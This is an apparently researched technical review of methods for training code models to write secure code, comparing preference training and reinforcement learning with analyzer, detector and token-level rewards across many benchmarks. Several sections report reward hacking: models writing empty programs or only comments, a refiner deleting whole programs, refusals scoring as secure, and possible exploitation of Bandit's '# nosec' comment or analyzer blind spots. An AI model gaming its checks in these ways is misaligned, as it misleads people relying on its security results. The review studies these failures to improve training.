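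Saqib and colleagues trained four models on DiSCo and counted an output as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit reported any issue, whether or not the prompt targeted it. The DPO and SimPO versions also appear to start from the fine-tuned model. These are the insecure shares on SecurityEval:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned | DPO | SimPO | LPO | HumanEvalX pass@1, fine-tuned → LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
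| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.5 → 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 36.5 → 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 37.1 → 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.2 → 38.9% |

SafeCoder's released models, which hadn't seen DiSCo, scored between 49.8% and 51.7%. Across all four models and four security benchmarks, DPO lowered the insecure share by an average of 0.3 points compared with fine-tuning, and LPO lowered it by 13 points. LPO raised the insecure share in one case, Phi-2 on the Copilot scenarios, a set of only 29 prompts.

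The loss of working code is larger than the table shows. On MBXP, the other programming benchmark, LPO scored 0.3 to 3.5 points below fine-tuning on all four models. Saqib and colleagues found that the preference-trained models sometimes added needless complexity, such as extra error handling.

The security and correctness scores also came from different prompts. The model was told to write a security note before the code on the security benchmarks, but to write the code directly on the correctness benchmarks, HumanEvalX and MBXP. The results therefore don't show how often a program written after a security note works.

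Removing one part of LPO at a time from StarCoder2 gave these results:

| Version | Insecure, SecurityEval | pass@1, HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without the mask | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the fine-tuning term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without the security note | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without the first stage | 12.1% | 35.5% |

The version without the mask is the SimPO baseline, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, so it differs from full LPO in more than the mask. Saqib and colleagues used the same β and γ for the version without the fine-tuning term, which makes that version a better comparison with the baseline. Between these two, the mask accounts for a drop from 32.0% to 8.0%, unless a higher learning rate explains part of it. Pass@1 also fell by 11 points, and adding the fine-tuning term recovered that loss.

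Removing the security note from training halves pass@1 on HumanEvalX, which is odd because the HumanEvalX prompt never asks for the note. One possible explanation is that a model trained with the note learns to write defensively only after a security note, while a model trained without it writes defensively all the time. The paper attributes the effect more generally to over-optimization for security, but has no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

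### What the vulnerable half adds

Yin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of fine-tuning and DPO. They took solutions to competitive programming problems and injected vulnerabilities into them, which gave 3,145 pairs. They then trained six models with fine-tuning on the secure half, DPO on both halves, or fine-tuning followed by DPO. These are their security rates on CyberSecEval:

| Model | Original | DPO | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
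|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the rate by an average of 13.8 points, and DPO alone raised it by 1.7. Adding DPO after fine-tuning gained another 0.2 points but increased training time from 122 to 331 minutes. Yin and colleagues' proposed loss, which gradually shifts from fine-tuning to DPO, beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.4 points.

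Yin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is enough when there is an objectively best answer. But some of the 13.8-point gain may come from copying the general style of competition programs, which rarely run system commands or open databases. An injected vulnerability changes little of the program, so DPO learns mostly from the change and the code that follows it, while fine-tuning learns from the whole solution. If the security fix itself were producing the gain, DPO should have captured more of it. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether the security-trained models still wrote working programs, so their results can't rule out this effect of style. DPO may also have done worse simply because its training was too weak.

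DPO may help when the fix is small. For weak hash functions, where the repair is often a single function name, DPO after fine-tuning raised the security rate from 91.2% to 94.2% overall, with gains on five of the six models. It didn't help with command injection or hard-coded passwords.

In *Tuning LLM in Secure Code Generation*, Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues (2025) also found little change from DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B mainly on a general set of correct and incorrect programs, and tried pairs from CVE fixes too. In their published comparison, the share of generated code that was vulnerable fell from 41.0% to 38.3% in C and rose from 36.4% to 42.6% in PHP. The average across eight languages stayed at about 36%. They had no fine-tuned model to compare with.

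Xu and colleagues show that ProSec's pairs work better than SafeCoder's under a preference loss. They never fine-tuned a model on the repaired programs alone, so ProSec also leaves open whether the preference loss was necessary.

That leaves LPO as the main evidence that preference training adds something. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* gives some independent support through its secure and vulnerable model copies. In a weighted count, 86% to 96% of the weight changes had the same sign in both copies after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 13% to 52% after LPO.

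Even so, LPO differs from fine-tuning both by using vulnerable programs and by concentrating on the changed tokens. In SafeCoder's experiments, removing the mask that restricts training to changed tokens hurt results more than removing the vulnerable programs on StarCoder-1B, and about as much on Phi-2. Fine-tuning on only the changed tokens of DiSCo's secure programs, with LPO's regularizer, would show how much the vulnerable programs contribute, but none of these papers reports that experiment.

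## Reinforcement learning with static-analyzer findings as the reward

Preference training needs a secure program for every pair, whereas reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the model's code. Several groups have used a static analyzer to provide that score. Their results depend heavily on what else they scored, because an empty file produces no findings and would get the highest score if the analyzer were used alone.

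### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A training step starts with a prompt, such as the mailing-list task, and the model samples several answers, called *rollouts*. Suppose it writes four programs that differ in one line:

```python
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))      # works, clean
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")  # works, flagged
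db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE name = ?", (email,))       # broken, clean
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE name = '" + email + "'")   # broken, flagged
```

The last two search the wrong column, so they don't remove Ann. Unit tests give each program 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The analyzer gives 1 if it reports no finding and 0 if it reports one. The training code combines the two scores into one reward *r* per rollout, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an *advantage*:

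$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

These are the advantages if the reward is the average of the two scores, and if it is their product:

| Rollout | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, clean | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Works, flagged | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Broken, clean | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Broken, flagged | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

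The update then makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

*G* is the number of rollouts, |*y<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of rollout *i*, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. Clipping limits the size of each update. With ε = 0.2, if a token in the best program started at a probability of 0.5, it stops affecting the clipped part of the loss once its probability reaches 0.6. The KL term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

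GRPO has no token mask, so every token in the first program gets an advantage of 1.41, including `DELETE FROM users`. The useful signal comes from comparing rollouts. With averaging, the placeholder appears in programs with advantages of 1.41 and 0, and the concatenation appears in programs with advantages of 0 and −1.41, so on balance the step makes the placeholder more likely relative to the concatenation. For the same reason, it makes `email` more likely relative to `name`.

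The drawback of averaging is that broken clean code gets the same reward as working vulnerable code. If the model writes a group of four broken programs and the analyzer flags three, the clean one gets the highest reward in the group and an advantage of 1.73.

Multiplying the test and analyzer scores fixes this, but if none of the four programs in a group is both working and clean, all four get zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often with a weak model. One small model discussed below wrote a working, clean program 3.7% of the time before training. If every task were equally hard, only 14% of its groups of four would contain one. A compromise is to add the scores but weight the tests more than the analyzer, which breaks the tie and still gives partial credit.

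### REAL

The fullest published test of an analyzer reward is REAL, described in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (NeurIPS 2025). Yao, Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Yao and colleagues wrote their own analyzer for 18 CWEs, partly because they found CodeQL ineffective on one of their task sets. For SQL injection, it rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, then traces user input to database calls much as CodeQL does. They tuned it to miss few flaws, even though this raises more false alarms, and argue that this pushes the model towards code that is easier to reason about. Le and colleagues made the opposite choice for their reward, because a model could learn from repeated false alarms to write over-defensive code that works less well.

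The reward averages the analyzer's verdict with the share of unit tests that the program passes:

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{function}}$$

A program that doesn't run gets −1. Because the second term is a fraction, a clean program that passes one test in ten scores 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 a vulnerable program gets for passing every test.

REAL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO has to train a second network to predict the reward a rollout will get. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus that prediction, so PPO doesn't need a group of rollouts for the same prompt.

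Yao and colleagues used two sets of security tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering 17 CWEs. SafeSQL, which they built with GPT-4.1, has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks about database queries. Their baselines included supervised fine-tuning on safe solutions to the training tasks:

| Model | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
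| 0.5B, original | 12.8% | 36.0% | 3.7% | 41.2% | 54.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.5B, fine-tuned | 87.2% | 50.6% | 45.7% | 57.6% | 87.1% | 55.3% |
| 0.5B, REAL | 58.5% | 79.9% | 39.6% | 76.5% | 89.4% | 69.4% |
| 7B, original | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| 7B, REAL | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

REAL had the highest joint rate in every case except on SecCodePLT+ with the smallest model. The 3B model's results were close to the 7B model's. SafeCoder and SVEN did far worse, with joint rates of 14.0% and 12.8% for the 7B model on SecCodePLT+, but they were apparently trained on their own data, which included no tasks in this format.

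Results on SecCodePLT+ show the tie between broken clean code and working vulnerable code. After training with REAL, 40% of the 0.5B model's programs had no findings but didn't work, and 19% worked but had a finding. For the 7B model, the figures were 21% and 14%.

Some of REAL's 15-point lead over fine-tuning on SecCodePLT+ may come from learning to avoid what the analyzer flags, because the same analyzer was used for both training and evaluation. The analyzer may also flag many safe programs. The fine-tuned 7B model solved 87% of the tasks after learning from solutions that were supposed to be safe, yet the analyzer flagged about half of its programs. Either the model learned how the solutions worked but not what made them safe, or the analyzer flags many safe solutions too. The second explanation would fit an analyzer tuned to accept false alarms. REAL's lead on SafeSQL is easier to trust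 because it also passed more functional tests there.

Training on one half of the reward at a time gave these results for the 7B model:

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyzer only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

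On SafeSQL, the share of the 7B model's programs that were clean fell from 88.2% to 5.9% after training on functional tests alone. The two smaller models also fell below 10%. This supports the suspicion that training a model to pass tests can make its code less secure, at least for SQL injection. Yao and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. One possibility is that concatenating strings is an easy way to get a complicated query right, and the tests don't penalize it. The 7B model dropped only about four points on SecCodePLT+, so the effect depends on the task.

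Training on the analyzer alone worked badly for a different reason. In early experiments with CyberSecEval tasks, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. In later tests, the 0.5B model got clean results on 92.7% of SecCodePLT+ tasks but solved only 7.3% of them.

Yao and colleagues also replaced the analyzer in the reward with the security unit tests that came with the tasks. The 7B model's joint rate was then 31.7% on SecCodePLT+ and 76.5% on SafeSQL, compared with 61.6% and 85.9% for REAL. They conclude that program analysis gives the better reward. But they also used the analyzer to judge which programs were clean, which favours the model trained on it. That can't explain why REAL's programs also passed more functional tests, so the analyzer may still have given a more useful signal. A fair comparison would need a check that neither model had trained on.

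The same method also improved maintainability when the type checker MyPy replaced the security analyzer. The 7B model's share of working programs without MyPy errors rose from 10.8% to 62.0%.

### PurpCode

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained a larger model with a reward that uses Amazon's commercial analyzer, CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python. The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams tried to make coding models misbehave and others tried to make them resist. The competition also used CodeGuru to determine whether code was vulnerable.

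The team collected 91,974 pieces of possibly vulnerable code, and CodeGuru confirmed 7,288 of them as vulnerable. When public code rarely broke a rule, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the rule's documentation and asked for code that broke it. They then had DeepSeek-R1 turn the confirmed examples into 69,000 prompts likely to lead a model into the same mistakes. Some ask for a function without mentioning security, while others supply harmless code whose natural continuation is vulnerable.

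The first stage of training is *rule learning*. The model gets a prompt with safety guidelines and notes on the security weaknesses likely to arise in the task, such as a reminder to load YAML files with `yaml.safe_load` because `yaml.load` can be unsafe. It writes eight answers, each with its reasoning, and the researchers keep one that passes the checks. They then fine-tune the model on the kept answers, leaving out the detailed notes so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. This resembles SecPI, except that by default the model learns from its own answers instead of a stronger teacher's.

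The second stage is GRPO on about 143,000 prompts. More than half are about code security, and the rest cover ordinary programming, basic security questions and requests for help with attacks. A response to a code-security prompt gets:

- 1 if it contains code and CodeGuru reports nothing
- 0.8 if it refuses and contains no code
- 0 if CodeGuru reports a finding

Liu and colleagues added the distinction between code and refusals because the model had learned that a response without code always counts as secure. The reward of 0.8 for refusing still encourages refusals when a task is hard to do safely. In a group with one clean program, one refusal and two flagged programs, the refusal has an advantage of 0.77. The training mix includes harmless questions to counteract this, and the final model refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

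Unit tests score the ordinary programming prompts, but the reward described for code-security prompts doesn't include any. The four mailing-list programs would therefore get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the broken program with no analyzer findings would get the same reward as the working one. The hope is that a model trained to write correct code on the ordinary prompts will also do so on the security prompts.

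These are the results after each stage for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which the team used for controlled comparisons:

| Benchmark | Checker | Original | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Competition attacks | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CWEval, Python | Functional and security checks | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
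| HumanEval+ | Unit tests | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | Unit tests | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Reinforcement learning raised all three scores that depend only on an analyzer. The gain on CodeLMSec is the most interesting because CodeQL graded that benchmark, so the model wasn't just learning CodeGuru's quirks. But a model can also score well on such benchmarks by refusing. SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, and Liu and colleagues attribute its success largely to refusals.

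CWEval is the only test here that requires the same program to be both correct and secure, and reinforcement learning didn't change the score on it. All the published CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which fits a set of about 25 tasks, so the gain over the original model would be a single task. The test is too small to rule out a real improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that the large gains on the other tests mean more code that is both secure and correct.

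The full 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model scored 80.8% on CyberSecEval and 94.8% on CodeLMSec. The best scores among the five other models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were 72.3% and 78.1%. Those five models are now more than a year old. On 1,000 conversations that attackers designed to break a smaller version of PurpCode, the 32B model wrote clean code 77.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

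The team also reports that reinforcement learning was ineffective without the rule-learning stage in a preliminary experiment. GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes, and the original model didn't produce good reasoning about security.

### A refiner that repairs finished code

Another team in the same competition, Purpl3pwn3rs from Carnegie Mellon, separated writing the code from securing it. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues describe a *refiner*, a second model that reads a finished program and rewrites it if it finds a flaw. The competition banned analyzers at answer time, so the refiner had to learn during training what CodeGuru would flag.

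The team tried several versions of the reward. The first gave 1 if CodeGuru found nothing in the rewritten program, 0 if it found something and −1 if there was no valid output. The refiner quickly learned to delete the whole program. The team then scaled the reward by the rewrite's similarity to a known fix. That stopped the deletions, but learning stalled because a correct repair can look quite different from the known fix.

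The next version used a language model to score each fix from 1 to 5 on how thorough it was and whether it preserved the program's function. This worked much better, but the refiner's answers got longer. On programs from the competition, they averaged 522 tokens with the similarity reward and 1,122 with the judge. One version's long answers caused timeouts in a tournament. The final reward favours shorter reasoning in successful answers and cuts the score to a tenth if the code reaches 800 tokens.

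Naik and colleagues also used GRPO to train an attacker model, rewarding it for writing vulnerable code that the refiner failed to fix. This produced 52,000 harder training examples.

CodeGuru found no issues in 84% to 89% of the final refiner's rewrites of flawed programs from four rounds of the competition, compared with 46% to 57% for a version with only supervised fine-tuning. The final refiner left pass@1 on a set of programming problems unchanged, while the fine-tuned version lowered it by 1.2 points. The unchanged pass@1 is decent evidence that the final refiner didn't achieve its fix rate by breaking code. The fix rate is weaker evidence of security, because CodeGuru was used for both the reward and the evaluation.

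### SecureCodeRL and the choice of analyzer

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used Bandit in a small pilot with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. Its reward weights functional correctness at 60% and Bandit's result at 40%. The functional part awards 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing something, and more for each test passed.

The evaluation had only 20 prompts per model, and Bandit flagged nothing in any output, including those of the model before reinforcement learning. The tasks came from competitive programming, so there was little for Bandit to find. The security term was the same for every program, so the pilot shows no effect on security. The functional results were also weak. The best version passed at least one test on one of the 20 prompts, and two other versions wrote valid Python less often than before.

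| System | Analyzer in the security reward | Algorithm | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Its own data-flow analyzer | PPO | 7B |
| PurpCode | CodeGuru | GRPO | 32B |
| Purpl3pwn3rs refiner | CodeGuru | GRPO | 8B |
| SecureCodeRL | Bandit | PPO | 1.3B |

None of these systems uses CodeQL or Semgrep findings directly as a reward, and a limited search found no others that do. This is a little surprising, because researchers often use CodeQL to filter training data and grade results. Le and colleagues gave CodeQL's findings to GPT-5.4-mini as feedback for repairing its own code, without training the model on them. Five rounds of this feedback raised its joint rate on CWEval by 6.7 points, so the findings contain some useful information.

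At the measured error rates, CodeQL would make a weak reward. If its result were averaged with the unit-test result, a working secure program would get an expected reward of 0.91 and a working insecure one 0.83, a gap of 0.08. With a perfect analyzer, the gap would be 0.5.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns, 2025) used a broader measure of code quality as the reward. Expert annotators who didn't know which model had written the code confirmed that quality improved. This shows that training on an automated score can produce code that people judge to be better, but a judgment of general quality doesn't establish that the code has fewer vulnerabilities.

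It is unclear whether frontier developers train on analyzer findings. The limited search found no account of it from them, and none of these papers describes a frontier developer's system trained this way. That is weak evidence either way, because companies publish few details of their reward functions. Amazon comes closest. It trained the 8B model that the refiner builds on and used its own analyzer to score the competition, but it built that model only for the competition.

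### Speed and wasted rollouts

Training may need thousands of analyzer results per step, and analyzers take a long time to start. Liu and colleagues first ran CodeGuru separately on each response, which was unacceptably slow. They then packed many responses into one fake repository, so CodeGuru started only once per batch, and divided the work by lines of code. This let CodeGuru check thousands of programs in less than a minute. CodeQL would probably need a similar approach, since it has to build a database before analyzing code.

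Many of these verdicts are also useless for training, because all the advantages are zero when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. Naik and colleagues used GRPO on their main model as well as the refiner. In the main model's run, 87.5% of the prompts had zero advantage because flaws had become too rare for rewards to differ within a group of five rollouts.

PurpCode chooses how many prompts to sample based on the share that were useful in the last batch. If 40% were useful and the next update needs 100 useful prompts, it samples 250. An existing method keeps sampling until it has enough and discards any extras, which wasted 15% of the useful prompts in PurpCode's setup. PurpCode's approach cut the average update time from 694 to 611 seconds.

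### Code that doesn't run

An analyzer may report nothing about a program because it can't parse it. Before training SecureCodeRL, Sijwali and Saha measured three larger models on similar problems. StarCoder2-7B wrote valid Python only 20.2% of the time but was rated 99.7% clean, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time and was rated 96.3% clean. A reward based on findings alone would favour StarCoder2-7B, even though most of its output isn't valid Python.

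REAL's penalty of −1 for code that doesn't run deals with this, but with GRPO such a penalty could also reinforce code that works but is vulnerable. If the broken, flagged program in the mailing-list example also crashed, the averaged rewards would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The crash would lower the group's average, giving the working vulnerable program an advantage of 0.33 instead of 0, so the update would make that program more likely.

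### What the rules cover

A reward can only discourage flaws that the analyzer has a rule for. MITRE lists 943 CWEs, and CodeGuru's 131 Python detectors cover only some of them. PurpCode's confirmed examples covered 90 CWEs, which is broad for this field. But one of the most common patterns among them was a resource leak, where a program opens a file and may not close it after an error. Such leaks are worth fixing, though an attacker can rarely do much with them. Because the pattern is so common, a model can improve its score considerably just by learning to close files.

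REAL's list of 18 CWEs includes missing authorization (CWE-862), which is hard for any data-flow rule to recognize because whether a check is required depends on the owner's policy. The paper says its analyzer follows similar principles for all 18, but explains in detail only how the analyzer detects SQL injection.

### Satisfying the rule without removing the flaw

Empty programs and deleted code are easy to notice, and a functional check mostly prevents them. A working program with a flaw that the analyzer misses is harder to catch, because it earns the full reward from both the functional check and the analyzer.

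Some tools provide an official way to do this. Bandit skips any line marked with the comment `# nosec`, which is meant for programmers who have checked a warning and decided it doesn't matter. With Bandit's default settings, a model could get the full security reward by adding that comment to the concatenated query. An option turns this behaviour off, and anyone using Bandit as a reward should use it. None of these papers reports a model that learned to add the comment, but it appears in public code, so a model could plausibly try it during training.

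There is no such switch for flaws that an analyzer can't follow, such as a dangerous query hidden in a helper function. A working program with one of these flaws gets the full reward every time. The model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot like this, whereas random errors would mostly slow training down. This requires no intent, because GRPO reinforces whatever scored well, and that includes both working programs with real fixes and working programs with flaws the analyzer misses.

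The original papers make it hard to tell how often this happens, because REAL and the refiner used the same analyzer for training and grading. When Le and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with REAL's analyzer and graded it with tests that ran the code, the reward kept rising after the joint rate started to fall.

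## Rewards from trained detectors and executed attacks

Because a code model can learn to earn rewards for vulnerable code that a static analyzer misses, some researchers have replaced the analyzer with a model trained to detect vulnerabilities, which doesn't depend on written rules. Others attack the running program and lower the reward if an attack succeeds. Detectors also miss some vulnerabilities, and in a comparison published in October 2026, models trained with attack-based rewards wrote considerably more code that was both secure and working than models trained with detectors.

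### SecCoderX's tasks and detector

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (February 2026) describes SecCoderX, which derives both its training tasks and its reward from vulnerability-detection datasets. These datasets contain many real flaws but no requests that would lead a model to write them. The developers showed each vulnerable function to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked what kinds of software might contain it. For example, a function that builds an SQL query by joining strings could belong to a login service or a reporting tool. For each kind of software, Gemini then wrote a programming task likely to lead to the same flaw, in a randomly chosen programming language. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

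Each task keeps the CWE of the original flaw, and during training the detector gets this CWE along with the code. The detector only has to decide whether a program contains, say, SQL injection, which is easier than searching for any flaw. But a program with a safe query and a hard-coded password could still get the full reward.

The detector is a version of Qwen3-8B. The developers first fine-tuned it on 37,000 labelled programs with explanations by GPT-4.1 of what the code does, which CWEs might apply and whether each was present. They then trained it with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

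On average across four test sets, the detector has a precision of 59% (the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable) and a recall of 81% (the share of vulnerable programs that it flags). Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67.9%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4.1 and 57.7% for Qwen3-8B before training. Without the CWE, the detector's F1 drops to 64.0%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the labels without explanations lowered its F1 to 53.8%.

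These scores are less impressive than they look. About half the programs in the test sets seem to be vulnerable, since the sets come largely from pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. On such a set, a detector that flagged every program would have an F1 of 66.7%, almost the same as SecCoderX's. On PrimeVul, a set of C and C++ functions from real vulnerability fixes, the detector's precision is 50.3%, about what random flagging would give.

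If half the programs are vulnerable, the average figures imply that the detector clears about 44% of secure programs and 19% of vulnerable ones, a gap of roughly 26 points. CodeQL's gap on CWEval was about 16 points, so the detector may give a somewhat stronger signal, although the test programs were different. The detector also gives no security reward to more than half of the secure programs. If those false alarms follow a consistent pattern, they can teach the model to avoid safe code.

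The developers also had practical reasons to prefer a detector. Besides being slow, many analyzers can't check a lone C function that doesn't compile.

### A reward without unit tests

SecCoderX's tasks have no unit tests, and writing good ones for 24,000 tasks would take a lot of work. The reward instead compares each rollout with the answer the model gave to the same task before security training. This assumes that a secure program of similar length and structure probably still does the same job.

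The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format score $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked code block. The security score $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector finds no flaw of the targeted kind and 0 if it finds one. The length score $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The structure score $r_{\text{ast}}$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the program's abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents its structure, is to that of the original answer, ignoring variable names.

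These are the rewards for some possible rollouts, all with the right format:

| Rollout | Security | Length | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, acceptable length, similarity 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, acceptable length | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter, similarity 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Insecure, 60% longer | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Empty but cleared by the detector, similarity 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
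| Secure, 60% longer, similarity 0.5 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −5 |

The last term keeps the model from learning to write nothing, as happened in REAL and PurpCode. A parameterized query scores well under this formula because it has as many lines as the concatenated one and nearly the same structure.

The formula works badly for fixes that need more code. A secure program that is 60% longer than the original answer scores −5, while an insecure one of the same length scores −1. Greater similarity lowers the secure program's score further, because the formula multiplies similarity by a negative length score. The model can add only three lines to a six-line answer before the length score becomes negative. That is enough for a simple bounds check but perhaps not for code that decides which web addresses a server may fetch.

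The reward also preserves whatever the original answer did, so if that program didn't work, the formula favours another one like it.

The developers removed the terms one at a time to find out which ones matter. The results appear to be for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, since the full version's scores match that model's. The joint rate here gives partial credit, so a secure program that passes half the tests counts as half a success. On CyberSecEval, which has no unit tests, a language model scored functionality.

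| Term removed | Security rate | Functionality | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Security | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| AST similarity | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
| Format | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the detector. Without it, the joint rate was 33.2%, close to the original model's 32.5%. Removing the length score did almost as much harm, perhaps because that score also multiplies the bonus for secure code.

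Dropping either the AST term or the format term slightly raised the joint rate. Differences of half a point are probably noise, so this doesn't show that the terms hurt, but it gives little reason to keep them if the joint rate is the goal. The AST term mainly trades security for functionality.

### Rewarding individual tokens

SecCoderX scores whole programs, so the tokens that make a program secure get no more credit than the rest. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, tried to reward the security-relevant tokens directly. This resembles SafeCoder's token mask, but the model writes the program itself, so there is no patched version from which to compute a mask in advance.

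They first built a dataset called PrimeVul+ with a pipeline named Vul2Safe. They took 3,289 vulnerable samples from PrimeVul, covering 14 CWEs, and had DeepSeek-R1 repair them over several rounds while reviewing its own work. CodeQL checked the repairs, and people audited a sample. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote prompts for the code. Some are feature requests worded in a way that suggests an unsafe implementation, and others are the beginning of a program for the model to complete.

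The resulting 2,500 tasks are ordered by difficulty, from detecting vulnerabilities to repairing them to writing secure code. The detection and repair tasks are for supervised fine-tuning, and the writing tasks are for reinforcement learning. The repair tasks seem useful, since the final model's security rate on CodeLMSec fell from 88.7% to 83.2% without them.

During reinforcement learning, a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each rollout and marks the tokens that implement a security measure. Each marked token gets a reward of 0.2. If the large model also finds a vulnerability, every token in the program gets an equal share of a penalty. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because many flaws are omissions, such as a missing check, and can't be traced to a particular token. PPO adds these rewards to the score from an ordinary reward model.

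Suppose a 100-token program uses a parameterized query, and the large model marks five of its tokens, which earn 1.0 in total. If the published cap of 0.2 applies to the whole program, a path traversal flaw in the same program would subtract at most 0.2, or 0.002 per token, leaving a total security reward of at least 0.8. A model could also earn more by writing extra checks, even if the program doesn't need them.

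The full method, called SRCode, did better than its parts on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Joint rate, CWEval C/C++ | Security rate, CodeLMSec | Security rate, CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Token rewards only | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

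Ordinary PPO after fine-tuning lowered all three scores, so reinforcement learning helped only with the token rewards. But the differences are small. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of 52 tasks and one program per task. If so, ordinary PPO lowered the fine-tuned model's score by one task, and SRCode raised it by three. The paper also gives a second CyberSecEval score for the fine-tuned model, 70.3%, so a change of two points there may mean little.

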